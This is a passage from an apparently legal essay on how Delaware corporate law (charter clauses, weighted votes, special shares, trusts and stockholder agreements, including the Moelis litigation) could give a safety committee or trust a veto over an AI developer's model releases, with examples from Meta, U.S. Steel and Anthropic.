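In the example, two votes per committee member are enough to stop the release because the committee is unanimous. For a 2–1 committee vote to stop it too, each member needs at least four votes.

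Weighted voting also changes the quorum. Under section 141(d), when directors have unequal votes, the DGCL's references to a majority of the directors mean a majority of the directors' votes. If each committee member has two votes on a release decision, the quorum for that decision seems to be six votes out of ten. The other four directors have only four votes, so the committee members could block the decision by all staying away. They could not do this if every director had one vote.

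However, extra votes can approve a release as well as stop one. With two votes each, the three committee members have six of the ten votes and could release a model over the objections of all four colleagues. With five votes each, any two committee members could. A company that wants only a veto would have to add a condition for release, such as the support of at least one director from outside the committee.

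The ice-cream maker Blue Bell has used unequal director votes. It needed money after a listeria outbreak and obtained a $125 million credit facility from an investment fund, Moo Partners, which also received the right to appoint one director with a third of the board's votes. Blue Bell then had eleven directors with fifteen votes, five of which belonged to the fund's appointee. When a stockholder sued over the outbreak, the courts counted votes rather than directors in deciding whether the board could consider the claim impartially, as Greco describes. That case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shows that Delaware judges give effect to unequal votes set out in a charter, though it did not test extra votes that apply to only one subject.

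A drafter must also decide whether the extra votes belong to particular directors or to whoever sits on the committee. If they belong to whoever sits on the committee, and the charter lets the board choose its members, the four directors in the majority can take the extra votes by appointing themselves to the committee in an ordinary 4–3 vote.

### A consent right for a named body

A charter could also forbid any release without the consent of a named body, such as a panel of outside safety researchers. The rule that only directors can sit on a board committee would not apply, because the panel would get its power from the charter under section 141(a). Stockholders could not use section 141(k) to remove the panel's members, because it covers only directors. In the example, the panel's refusal would stop the release even if all seven directors voted for it.

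The 75% share-issuance clause gives this design some support, because it made a board decision depend on the approval of the company's own stockholders. But Delaware courts have said much less about giving outsiders a veto over ordinary business. The closest analogy may be *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), in which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a charter arrangement for breaking board deadlocks.

### Who owes duties when power moves

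Section 141(a) transfers duties along with powers. Strine quoted Ernest Folk, a law professor whose draft shaped the statute's 1967 revision, as writing that those duties include fiduciary duties. Maxwell's lawyers had conceded that a charter could let even "the stupid nephew of the company's founder" set a record date, as long as he accepted fiduciary responsibility.

This changes little for the committee's members, who already owe fiduciary duties as directors, but it matters more for the four directors outside the committee. If the charter has taken the release decision away from them, they can hardly breach a duty by failing to make it. In *CA v. AFSCME*, the court rejected a reimbursement bylaw because it would have left directors with their duties but without the freedom to carry them out. That objection is weaker against a charter clause, though this is an inference, because the court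 did not rule on one.

Outside researchers on the panel would take on duties they may not expect. A member who refused every release because she thought nobody should build such models could face a claim that she was not acting for the corporation. She would have more room in a public benefit corporation, because the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit would presumably pass to her. She would still lack some of a director's protection, because section 141(e), which covers good-faith reliance on experts, mentions only directors and members of board-designated committees.

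In *Moelis*, Laster was unconvinced by an argument similar to one the panel might make, that it has no board power because it can only say no. He quoted the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge's remark that "the power to review is the power to decide".

A company could avoid some of this difficulty by writing a rule that leaves nobody any discretion. Strine held that section 141(a) lets a charter withdraw authority from the board without giving it to someone else, as Maxwell's fixed record date did. A charter might likewise forbid the release of any model that scores above a stated level on a named test of dangerous capabilities. The testers would measure the model but not decide whether to release it. But the test could soon be out of date, and replacing it would take a charter amendment.

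### Facebook's protected privacy committee

Facebook (now Meta) is an example of how a charter can protect committee members from removal. In July 2019, the US government accused the company of violating an earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order. The settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which required a privacy committee of only independent directors.

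The order gave this committee access to information and some control over appointments, but no veto over products. Management must brief the committee every quarter. The committee also meets quarterly with an outside assessor of the company's privacy programme, including a session without management. The company cannot appoint or remove the assessor unless a majority of the committee approves.

Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) has since extended the committee's oversight to product compliance, including the development and use of AI. The committee can also reject management's choice of privacy compliance officers, and only a majority of the committee can remove them. It still has no stated power to stop a launch. A committee charter sets out the committee's mandate and is not part of the certificate of incorporation, which is also often called a charter. Meta's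 committee charter also states that it is not meant "to establish by its own force any legally binding obligations".

The members have limited influence over products, but their seats are well protected. The board can remove a member from the committee only if a separate nominating committee of independent directors recommends it. The FTC also dictated an amendment to the company's certificate of incorporation to stop stockholders from punishing members by removing them from the board. Under the amendment, removing a privacy committee member solely for good-faith work on the committee takes two-thirds of the voting power, even if stockholders give another reason as a pretext.

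Even Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't control enough votes to meet this threshold. Entities linked to him held about 56.1% of the votes in October 2026, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). They could approve a restated charter by written consent once the board had adopted it, but they would need about 11 percentage points more to remove a director for defending users' privacy.

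The protection has gaps. Stockholders can still remove a committee member by the ordinary vote for an unrelated reason, and a member who believes the reason is a pretext would have to prove it. The amendment also covers only removal, so it does not guarantee re-election. Much of the protection's strength comes from outside corporate law, because the order forbids the company to change the removal clause until at least April 2040. An AI developer that adopted a similar clause voluntarily would have no regulator preventing it from changing the clause.

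In the example company, a two-thirds rule would require 67 of the 100 votes to remove a safety director over a refusal. Only the founders and investors together have that many votes, whereas any two of the three groups can remove a director under the default majority rule.

### A model clause and its gaps

In a note on a dispute over preferred stock, Morris James warned that anyone who wants a veto in a charter should be "clear and complete". A company might begin with one sentence:

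> The corporation shall not release a new AI model without the approval of the Safety Committee.

This looks strong enough to stop the launch in the example, but the four directors could exploit several gaps.

The sentence does not define "release". The four could offer the model to 10,000 paying customers as a "preview", license it to a single large partner, or present it as an update to an existing model rather than a "new" one. A court might reject each argument, but the model could be in use long before then.

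The clause also doesn't mention internal use. The company could use the model to write its software or run its research for months without giving outsiders access. Some companies may want to allow this. If the veto is meant to cover internal use, the clause should state that and exempt testing, because the committee needs test results to decide.

As written, the clause blocks a release if the committee does nothing. That protects the veto, but two of the three members could block releases indefinitely by not attending, since one member is not a quorum. The opposite rule, which allows a release unless the committee objects within ten days, would let management deliver the safety evaluations on the ninth day. Any deadline should therefore be counted from the day the committee receives the full evaluation, and the clause should state what happens if the committee hasn't decided by then.

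The most serious omission is a rule on who fills the committee's seats. Without one, the four can replace the members, as they could under a bylaw, and the new committee can approve the release without violating the clause.

A fuller version could read:

> (a) The corporation shall not make a release, or allow a company it controls to make one, without the Safety Committee's prior written approval. Neither the board nor any officer may give that approval in the Committee's place. (b) "Release" means giving anyone outside the corporation access to an AI model, to a modified version of it, or to its weights, for any length of time. It also means using a model within the corporation for any purpose other than testing. (c) The Committee shall decide within 30 days of receiving a complete safety evaluation. If it does not decide in that time, the corporation shall not make the release. (d) The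 Committee consists of three directors. A member leaves the Committee only by resigning from it or by ceasing to be a director. The remaining members choose a replacement from among the other directors.

The "weights" in paragraph (b) are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The definition also covers minor corrections, so the committee would need to approve routine updates in advance, by category. Paragraph (c) still lets absent members block a release, but it makes their failure to decide a breach of the charter, which someone could challenge in court.

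Paragraph (d) stops the four directors from replacing the committee, but it does not stop the stockholders. Under the default rule, any two of the three groups in the example could remove two safety directors from the board. The remaining safety director would then have to choose replacements from directors who might all favour the release, and the new committee could approve it 2–1. If the stockholders removed all three safety directors, nobody would be left to choose their successors, and the company could not release anything until it amended its charter. One way to protect the seats is to let holders of a separate class of shares elect the safety directors. Section 141(k) then allows only those holders to remove them without cause.

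## Giving the veto to the holder of a special share

A separate class of shares can protect the safety directors' seats, and it can also carry the veto itself. The charter creates one share whose holder must consent before the company releases a model, and the company issues that share to someone outside the board. The four directors in the example would then need the holder's consent, and they could not avoid that requirement by replacing the committee or winning an ordinary stockholder vote.

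### How a share comes to carry a consent right

Section 151(a) of the DGCL lets a corporation issue classes of stock with whatever voting powers and special rights its charter states. Start-ups routinely use this provision to issue investors preferred stock (shares with rights that ordinary shares lack) whose holders must agree before the company sells itself or takes on large debts. A charter could use the same technique to require a shareholder's consent before a model release, though that would be an unusual use of it.

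A company can create the share by an ordinary charter amendment. It can move faster if its charter already contains "blank check" authority, a clause that authorises a number of preferred shares and expressly leaves their terms to the board. In that case, the directors adopt a resolution fixing the terms, file a certificate of designations with the state, and issue the share. Under section 151(g), the certificate has the effect of a charter amendment, although the stockholders do not vote on it.

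To take the right away once someone holds the share, the board has to propose a charter amendment, and section 242(b)(2) gives each class a separate vote on any amendment that would change its rights for the worse. If the class consists of one share, its holder decides that vote alone. A simple majority of directors can therefore create a veto that no later board can repeal by resolution. A board that tried to do the same through an irrevocable resolution would probably fail after *Quickturn*.

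A board that used blank check authority this way could still face a challenge, even though the veto would be in the right document. Directors who issued the share a week before losing an election would be restricting their successors without having asked the stockholders, and a court would scrutinize their motives. In *Moelis*, Laster mentioned a board-issued golden share as a lawful option for the founder, though he did not have to decide the point. A company that has time would do better to hold a stockholder vote.

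### Blocking, electing and breaking ties

Descriptions of special shares often conflate the right to block a named action, the right to elect directors, and the right to elect a director with a casting vote. These rights affect a disputed release very differently. In the table, the example company's seven directors favour the release 4–3 before the special share is taken into account.

| Right attached to the share | What happens to the release |
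|---|---|
| Consent to any release | It stops if the holder refuses, even if all seven directors want it |
| Election of the three safety directors | It passes 4–3 |
| Election of four of the seven directors | It fails if all four vote against it |
| Election of an eighth director with a casting vote | It fails 4–4 if she opposes it, before she uses the casting vote |

The holder of a right to elect directors can choose cautious directors and replace them later, but cannot instruct them how to vote, because they owe their duties to the corporation and all its stockholders.

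A tie already defeats a board motion, so a casting vote adds only the power to pass a motion when the directors are evenly split. That power helps a company whose directors are deadlocked, but it doesn't help a drafter who wants to stop releases.

### *Lehrman v. Cohen* and the tie-breaking share

The leading authority on special shares is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). It concerned Giant Food, a grocery company that the Cohen and Lehrman families had controlled equally since 1935. The Cohens owned the Class AC stock and the Lehrmans the Class AL stock, and each class elected two of the four directors. After Samuel Lehrman died in 1949, his children quarrelled over shares. A settlement let his son Jacob acquire all the AL stock, but the Cohens insisted on a fifth director so that a split between the families could not deadlock the board.

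On 31 December 1949 the company amended its charter to create a third class of stock, AD, with a single share whose holder would elect the fifth director. The share paid no dividends, and in a liquidation its holder would get only its $10 par value. The company could redeem it for $10 if four of the five directors agreed. Every stockholder and director approved the plan. The share went to Joseph Danzansky, the company's lawyer since 1944, who elected himself to the board and served for more than 14 years without having to break a tie.

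On 1 October 1964 the stockholders voted to give Danzansky a 15-year executive contract at $67,600 a year, with options on 25,000 shares. The Cohens' stock and Danzansky's own share outvoted Jacob Lehrman's stock. The board made Danzansky president the same day by 3–2, with both Lehrman directors opposed. In December he resigned as a director and used his share to elect Millard West, an investment banker and former Lehrman director. Jacob Lehrman sued the day Danzansky resigned, arguing that the share had been illegal from the start.

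Lehrman called the new class of stock a disguised voting trust, an arrangement in which stockholders hand their votes to a trustee, and which Delaware then limited to ten years. The court disagreed because both families still voted all their own stock. The new class had diluted their voting power, as any new voting stock does, but had not separated their votes from their shares. Lehrman also argued that a share with a vote and almost no financial stake violated public policy. The court answered that section 151(a) permits stock with only voting rights or only property rights.

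Lehrman's remaining argument, the most relevant to a release veto, was that directors may not delegate their duty to manage the company, and that the other four had in effect made the AD director their arbitrator. The court accepted the general rule but held that it did not apply, because the stockholders had made the delegation through the charter, where Section 141(a) let them provide for how the company would be managed. Lehrman relied on *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), in which eight directors had to send a question to an arbitrator if seven of them could not agree. The court distinguished that case because the parties had made their agreement outside the charter.

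Like Danzansky's share, a release share would carry one governance right and no real financial stake. But his share worked through a director, who attended meetings and owed fiduciary duties, whereas the holder of a release share could block a release without sitting on the board. The court also stressed that the stockholders had acted unanimously, but stockholders do not vote on the terms of a blank check share. A challenger would start with these two differences, though neither looks fatal, since section 141(a) requires a charter provision and does not mention unanimity.

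Lehrman also claimed that Danzansky's appointment as president broke the families' agreement and breached fiduciary duties, but that claim was not part of the appeal. The court therefore upheld the share without deciding whether anyone had misused it.

### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, a Delaware corporation, after negotiating national security terms with the US government. As part of the deal, U.S. Steel issued the government one share of Class G preferred stock that carries veto rights. Those rights are in U.S. Steel's charter, and the government has a separate national security agreement with the two companies.

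Under the charter, U.S. Steel needs written consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, reincorporate abroad, or transfer production or jobs out of the country. It also needs consent to cut or delay the investment Nippon promised, and to close or idle certain plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint one director. While Donald Trump is president, he or his designee decides whether to consent. After that, the Treasury and Commerce departments decide.

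The share soon had an effect without a court order. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told the company's chief executive that the president would use the share to block the plan.

An AI developer could give a trust a similar share, but the trust would lack the government's leverage. U.S. Steel's directors had to consider tariffs, contracts and the government's other powers over a foreign-owned steelmaker. No Delaware court appears to have tested the vetoes attached to this share, but they show why a drafter should name the specific acts that need consent and say who gives it. An AI developer would also need to define "release" carefully, because it is less clear-cut than moving a headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

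### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mainly uses its special shares to elect directors. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stock began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, described five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 17 November 2026, kept the same division of votes.

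| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
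| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust is the oldest part of this structure. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created Class T by charter amendment when it closed its Series C funding round. The trustees were to elect one director out of five at first, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus, the trust now elects four of seven directors, a right it has had since February 2026. The general vote elects the other three, so the founders' single share decides those seats by itself.

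The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that they include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

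### What Anthropic's trust can do about a release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as a body that can stop company decisions. On the terms reported elsewhere, it can do so only indirectly. The S-1 expressly states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The cover of the filing adds that Class T generally votes only to elect and remove its own directors. A trustee who opposed a new Claude model would have to persuade the directors the trust elected, or join the other trustees in replacing them.

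*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September, before the public offering. The certificate required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The company can go ahead once it has given notice, so this requirement does not give the trust a right of consent. A duty to report the transfer of a model may also not cover an ordinary launch, in which customers use the model on the developer's servers and never receive a copy.

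Four of the seven directors can block any release that comes to a board vote, if all four of the trust's seats are filled. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. A 3–3 vote would normally defeat a motion to release, but the September certificate let the chief executive break ties, provided he was a director without a conflict of interest. So the trust's directors could all have voted against a release and still lost. Zinner also notes that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without that approval, it could be sure of filling only three.

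### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Much of the earlier discussion of the trust cited a threshold of 85%. In March 2026, an automated check by Longterm Wiki traced the figure to an older certificate of incorporation. From November 2025, changing the trust's rights under that certificate required either 85% of the voting power or an alternative route based on 75% of the founders' voting common stock. So before the offering, a very large majority of investors could in principle have ended the arrangement. Some scholars favour such a power because they fear that guardians of a mission may defeat it (Fortune, 2026).

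The 85% figure does not describe the structure in the S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Popular AI describes Class E as a vote on specified protections. The two accounts are consistent if changing the trust's rights requires both the founders' majority of the general vote and a separate vote of the employees' Class E shares. That is an inference, and the charter now in force is the source for the exact percentages.

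If the 85% rule applied to today's general vote, the founders would have 50.1% of the vote and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70% of all Class A votes. Outside investors would have a real say. But under the arrangement Mowshowitz describes, the founders and their staff could set the trust aside, and they know most about a disputed model and may also be the most eager to release it.

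The trust's documents may give stockholders another way to override it. In the September certificate, loops found nothing that let other stockholders do so. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. He presumed that the trust agreement, then unpublished, let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

The Class T share has no expiry date, but the founders can lose the power that the Class F share gives them. According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, and the share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

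### A release share for the example company

A share that covers releases and nothing else would give a trust less power than Anthropic's trust has over the board, but more over a launch. The example company could add these terms to its charter, with "release" defined as in the committee clause:

> The corporation shall not make a release without the prior written consent of the holder of the Class S share. The Class S share has no other vote, except as the law requires, and no right to dividends. Only the trustees of the Safety Trust may hold it. The corporation may redeem it only with the holder's written consent.

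Suppose the company adopted this arrangement a year before the dispute. The committee refuses the release, the board votes 4–3 to ship, and the trustees read the safety evaluations and withhold consent. The release is now forbidden, and would be even if all seven directors voted for it. If the founders, investors and employees cast all 100 of their votes to repeal the clause, they would fail, because the amendment would also need the vote of the one Class S share.

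The last two sentences of the clause keep the board from redeeming the share and limit who can hold it. Giant Food could redeem Danzansky's share for $10 with the votes of four of its five directors, and a similar term would let the example company's board buy back the veto at face value. Without the limit on who can hold the share, the trustees could sell it to an investor who wanted the model on the market.

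A company might prefer to involve the trust only after the safety committee has refused a release. The trustees would then have fewer decisions to make, but the four directors could bypass the trustees by appointing a committee more willing to approve releases. To prevent this, the charter would also have to protect the committee's seats or require the trust's consent to changes in the committee's membership.

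### Who should hold the share

The veto's value depends on its holder's willingness to use it. An investor has money at stake in the launch and may trade consent for better terms in the next funding round. A founder may care about safety but still own a large part of the company, and the charter has to say what happens to the share when the founder dies or leaves. A government agency is more independent of the company but may refuse consent for reasons that have little to do with the model's safety.

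A non-profit or a trust can outlast its members and need not have a financial interest. OpenAI's non-profit, for example, elects its directors through Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting class of the same name. Trustees also need information and technical advice to decide. With ten days before a launch, four part-time trustees without technical staff would depend on whatever the company sent them. The charter could entitle them to the complete evaluation and to money for their own experts. Because the clause treats silence as a refusal, the company would have good reason to supply both quickly.

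Trustees can also approve releases too easily. Those who choose their own successors may gradually come to pick people the company's management likes, and stockholders cannot vote them out.

### Whether the holder owes duties to the company

Stockholders may normally vote as they please, including for selfish reasons. They owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its other stockholders only if they control the corporation. A holder of a consent right can become a controller by using that right aggressively, as a venture capital firm did in *Basho Technologies Holdco B v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018).

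Georgetown's preferred stock in Basho, a database company, gave it the right to block certain transactions, including new financing. When Basho ran short of cash, Georgetown blocked its other sources of money and then pressed the company into a funding round on Georgetown's terms. Vice Chancellor Laster held that Georgetown had taken effective control for the purpose of that deal, and that the deal was unfair. He awarded about $20 million in damages, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2019.

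Georgetown was liable in *Basho* because it used its vetoes to block the company's alternatives until only Georgetown's own offer remained. In *Superior Vision Services v. ReliaStar* (2006), by contrast, the Court of Chancery held that a large stockholder does not become a controller merely by exercising a contractual right that limits what the company can do. A trust that refuses an unsafe model and asks for nothing in return is much closer to the stockholder in *Superior Vision*. If the trust refused every model until the company hired the trustees' consulting firm, it would face a serious risk of liability under *Basho*.

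The 2025 version of section 144 makes a *Basho* claim harder to bring. A stockholder now counts as controlling only if it has a majority of the votes, can choose a majority of the board, or has both at least a third of the voting power and the power to exercise managerial authority. The Class S share has no ordinary votes, so its holder appears to fall outside this definition. Anthropic's trust appears to fall within it because the trust can choose most of the directors.

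Controllers have more freedom to preserve the status quo than to change it. In *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores* (2024), the controlling stockholder, Eddie Lampert, removed two directors and changed the bylaws to stop a committee's plan to liquidate much of the business. Laster held that a controller who uses voting power to change the status quo must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but owes no such duty when voting to keep things as they are. Lampert had acted within those limits when he removed the directors. By analogy, a trust that refuses consent to a release leaves the company where it was, but it would need better reasons to dismiss directors for supporting the release, because that changes the status quo.

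Someone could still argue that, under section 141(a), the holder of the Class S share took on the board's duties along with the veto. The holder would reply that the veto is a right attached to stock under section 151(a), like the consent rights that investors routinely use in their own interest. Courts have generally treated those rights as contractual, which favours the holder. But consent rights usually protect an investment, and a trust that has none looks more like someone managing part of the business. No court has decided whether a release veto carries the board's duties. A cautious trustee would record reasons for a veto that also make sense for the company, such as the harm a dangerous failure would do to it.

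Holding the share in trust adds a second set of duties, which the trustees owe under the trust agreement. If the agreement tells them to prevent harm from advanced AI, they may have to refuse a profitable release even when most stockholders want it. In a public benefit corporation whose stated benefit matches the trust's purpose, the two sets of duties will rarely conflict. In an ordinary corporation, trustees who owe both might breach one set by fulfilling the other.

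Somebody must also be able to hold the trustees to their purpose. A trust to promote the safe development of AI has no obvious beneficiaries who can sue, as a family trust does. Anthropic has said that its trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They are well placed to challenge a trustee who blocks too many releases, but have little reason to challenge one who approves every release. The example company's trust agreement could give the right to sue to an outsider with no stake in its releases, such as a university or a safety institute.

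## The Moelis case: when a stockholder agreement takes too much from the board

The example company could also give the Safety Trust its veto through a stockholder agreement, which is a contract about governance between a corporation and one or more of its stockholders. A board can approve one without a stockholder vote or a state filing, so this is much quicker than a charter amendment. But section 141(a) makes no exception for contracts. The *Moelis* litigation concerned how far such a contract can restrain a board. The Court of Chancery struck down a founder's consent rights in 2024, and the Delaware Supreme Court restored them in 2026 without deciding whether they were lawful.

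### The founder's agreement

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank in 2007 and ran it as chief executive and chairman. In 2014 he took it public through a new holding company. On 15 April, the day before trading began, the holding company signed a stockholder agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The prospectus had disclosed the planned agreement, so investors in the offering had notice of it.

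The agreement required the board to get Moelis's written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, issuing preferred stock, appointing or dismissing senior officers, adopting the annual budget, selling the company, settling an important lawsuit and changing the company's name. The board needed his consent even to approve a plan to do any of these things.

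Other terms dealt with the board's membership. The board could have no more than eleven seats, and Moelis could name candidates for a majority of them. The company had to nominate his candidates and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. The board had to recommend them to the stockholders, and if one of his designees left, the board had to appoint another person he chose. A final term entitled his designees to the same share of seats on every committee as they held on the board. The directors therefore could not form a committee without his designees unless he agreed.

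These rights became more important as Moelis sold shares. Just after the offering, he controlled 96.8% of the votes and could have removed every director. By the 2024 ruling, he had 40.4% of the votes and about 6.5% of the equity. The consent rights would last as long as he kept roughly 4.5 million shares and a stake of at least 5%, and met a few personal conditions. The board could not end them, because even dismissing him as chief executive required his consent.

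A pension fund that had bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023. It brought a facial challenge, so it had to show that the terms could never operate lawfully. An as-applied challenge, by contrast, attacks a particular use of a term.

### Governance or commerce

Every contract restricts a board to some degree. A company that has promised to buy all its steel from one mill cannot buy from another, and many loan agreements treat paying a dividend as a default. Moelis & Company argued that a court could not distinguish such contracts from its own stockholder agreement, so a ruling against the agreement would threaten them all. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, compared this argument to the puzzle about heaps, in which adding one grain of wheat never makes a heap, so no pile of wheat is a heap. He answered that judges can compare a contract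 with clear examples of each type, much as people can tell a housecat from a lion.

After reviewing some twenty Delaware cases, Laster concluded that the successful challenges had all concerned a company's internal governance, although no earlier judge had stated this as a rule. He therefore asked first whether the disputed terms divided power among people inside the company or were part of an ordinary deal with an outsider. He listed seven signs that help distinguish the two, all of which are matters of degree and none of which is essential.

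| Sign | Typical commercial contract | Moelis's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the DGCL | Usually none | Section 218, on agreements among stockholders |
| Other party | A supplier, customer or lender | The founder, who was also chief executive and chairman |
| Subject of the terms | What each side will supply or pay | How the board may authorise the company to act |
| Underlying exchange | Goods, services or money | None that was evident |
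| Purpose of the restrictions | To protect the deal, such as a lender's repayment | Control itself |
| Usual remedy | Damages | An injunction |
| Duration | Limited, or the company can end it | Indefinite, and the board could not end it |

All seven pointed to governance. When Laster asked what the company had received in return for these rights, its lawyers could cite only the conditions for keeping the rights and Moelis's employment agreement, which was a separate contract. The remedy also mattered, because a company that breaks a supply contract can usually pay damages instead of performing, but a court could hardly put a price on Moelis's consent. To enforce his rights, the court would have to order the board to act or not to act.

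Not every Delaware judge has accepted this approach. In *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), Strine argued that courts should treat such contracts as lawful and use fiduciary duties to deal with any abuse. Laster thought this would discard half of Delaware's two-part review of corporate acts, and that the weight of precedent was against it. Under Strine's approach, a court reviewing a release veto would ask whether the directors had good reasons for granting it, and an honest wish to prevent harm might be enough, while under Laster's the veto could fail no matter how good their reasons were.

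### The *Abercrombie* test

A governance term in a contract is invalid only if it restricts the directors too much. The test comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), the arbitration case that Jacob Lehrman cited against the tie-breaking share. Six of the company's ten stockholders chose eight directors, a majority of the board. The six had agreed to remove any of these directors who did not vote as seven of the eight, or the arbitrator, decided.

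Chancellor Seitz struck down the voting arrangement. One stockholder, Ralph Davies, was also a director and had promised to vote as instructed, which was clearly unlawful. The other directors had made no such promise, but the threat of removal was enough to invalidate the arrangement, because it "tends to limit in a substantial way the freedom of director decisions" on management policy. The Delaware Supreme Court later invalidated the whole agreement on a different ground, but it has since adopted Seitz's test, including in *Quickturn*.

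The test also covers contracts that restrict the board indirectly. Writing "the company shall not" instead of "the board shall not" does not avoid the test if the matter requires a board decision. A contract can also fail if it formally leaves the directors free to act but penalizes the company so severely that they dare not. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive could claim severance worth as much as $1 billion if a third of the board changed, and the Court of Chancery let a challenge proceed. An AI developer that promised to pay a trust $5 billion for any release without its consent could face the same objection.

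Moelis's eighteen consent rights directly limited the board. The pension fund challenged them individually and together, but Laster ruled only on the full set. He held that together they let the directors manage the company only as far as Moelis permitted. He expressly left open whether a smaller set of rights might be valid.

### Why calling the rights vetoes changed nothing

The company argued that Moelis only had the power to refuse. The directors could still vote as they thought best, and in almost ten years he had never used his rights to stop them. The holder of a release veto would probably defend it the same way.

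Laster replied that the agreement went further than a veto, since it barred the board from acting until Moelis had approved. But he added that rewriting the terms as eighteen vetoes would make no difference, because a ban that one person can waive restrains a board as much as a requirement to get that person's consent. The directors would have to bring proposals to Moelis as managers bring them to a board.

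Laster also counted the lack of any refusals against the company. Directors who expect a refusal may never make the proposal, and he found it hard to believe that the board and Moelis had simply agreed on everything for a decade. He compared the rights to nuclear weapons, which can deter an enemy without being launched. A release veto could work the same way if a company stopped developing models that it expected the trust to refuse.

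The company's last argument on this point was that the terms did no harm while Moelis and the board agreed. Laster answered that the terms had no effect when they agreed. The terms mattered only when the board wanted to act and Moelis objected, and the facial challenge succeeded because they always restrained the board unlawfully in that situation.

One of Laster's footnotes is more helpful to a trust. He wrote that if a reviewer has wide discretion to block or reverse decisions, the power to review amounts to a power to decide, and that narrower powers have less effect. A trust that can refuse a model only if the model fails a named safety test has a narrower power than one that can refuse for any reason.

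### Seats on the board and its committees

Three of the terms on board membership survived. Any stockholder can nominate directors, and the company could legitimately bargain with Moelis over how he used that right. So it could agree to let him name candidates, to nominate those candidates itself, and to take practical steps such as listing them on the proxy card that stockholders use to vote.

The duty to recommend his candidates was invalid because a board's recommendation must reflect what the directors actually think. The duty to fill vacancies with his choices was invalid because the charter left that decision to the directors. The eleven-seat limit had no effect at the time because the charter and bylaws set the same maximum, but Laster held that it would unlawfully restrain the board if those documents ever allowed more seats.

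He relied on *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979) for vacancies and board size. A foundation's trustees, who served as its directors, had agreed in advance on who would succeed each of them and on always having four board members. Three of them later voted to rescind the agreement and asked the Court of Chancery to confirm that it had never bound them. The court did so, reasoning that trustees must use their best judgment when a vacancy arises.

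The term on committees matters most for a safety committee. Laster held that it violated section 141(a), because it took the choice of members away from the directors, and section 141(c)(2), which gives the board the power to "designate" committees. The company argued that designating a committee means creating it, not choosing its members. But the company's own law firm had once given the opposite opinion about a bylaw that would have let a single director pick a committee's members, and Laster adopted that reasoning.

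On this view, the example company could not validly promise the trust by contract that its nominees would always hold two of the three seats on the safety committee. The board could appoint those nominees but would have to remain free to replace them.

### The charter route and two more rulings

Laster accepted that some people would find it bizarre for the law to forbid these rights in a contract but allow most of them in a charter or a golden share. Delaware courts still judge each route by its own rules. Laster saw a practical benefit in requiring the charter, because it makes unusual arrangements easier for investors to see and leaves the legislature and the courts to decide how far those arrangements can go.

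The Court of Chancery followed the same reasoning in two more cases that year, *Wagner v. BRP Group* and *Seavitt v. N-able*. According to the later summary by Laster (2026) in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, the court again found violations of section 141(a) and also held that particular consent rights conflicted with more specific sections of the DGCL, including those on officers, charter amendments and mergers. Those rulings gave challengers a second argument, because a consent right could fail for interfering with a statutory procedure even if it left the board free in other respects.

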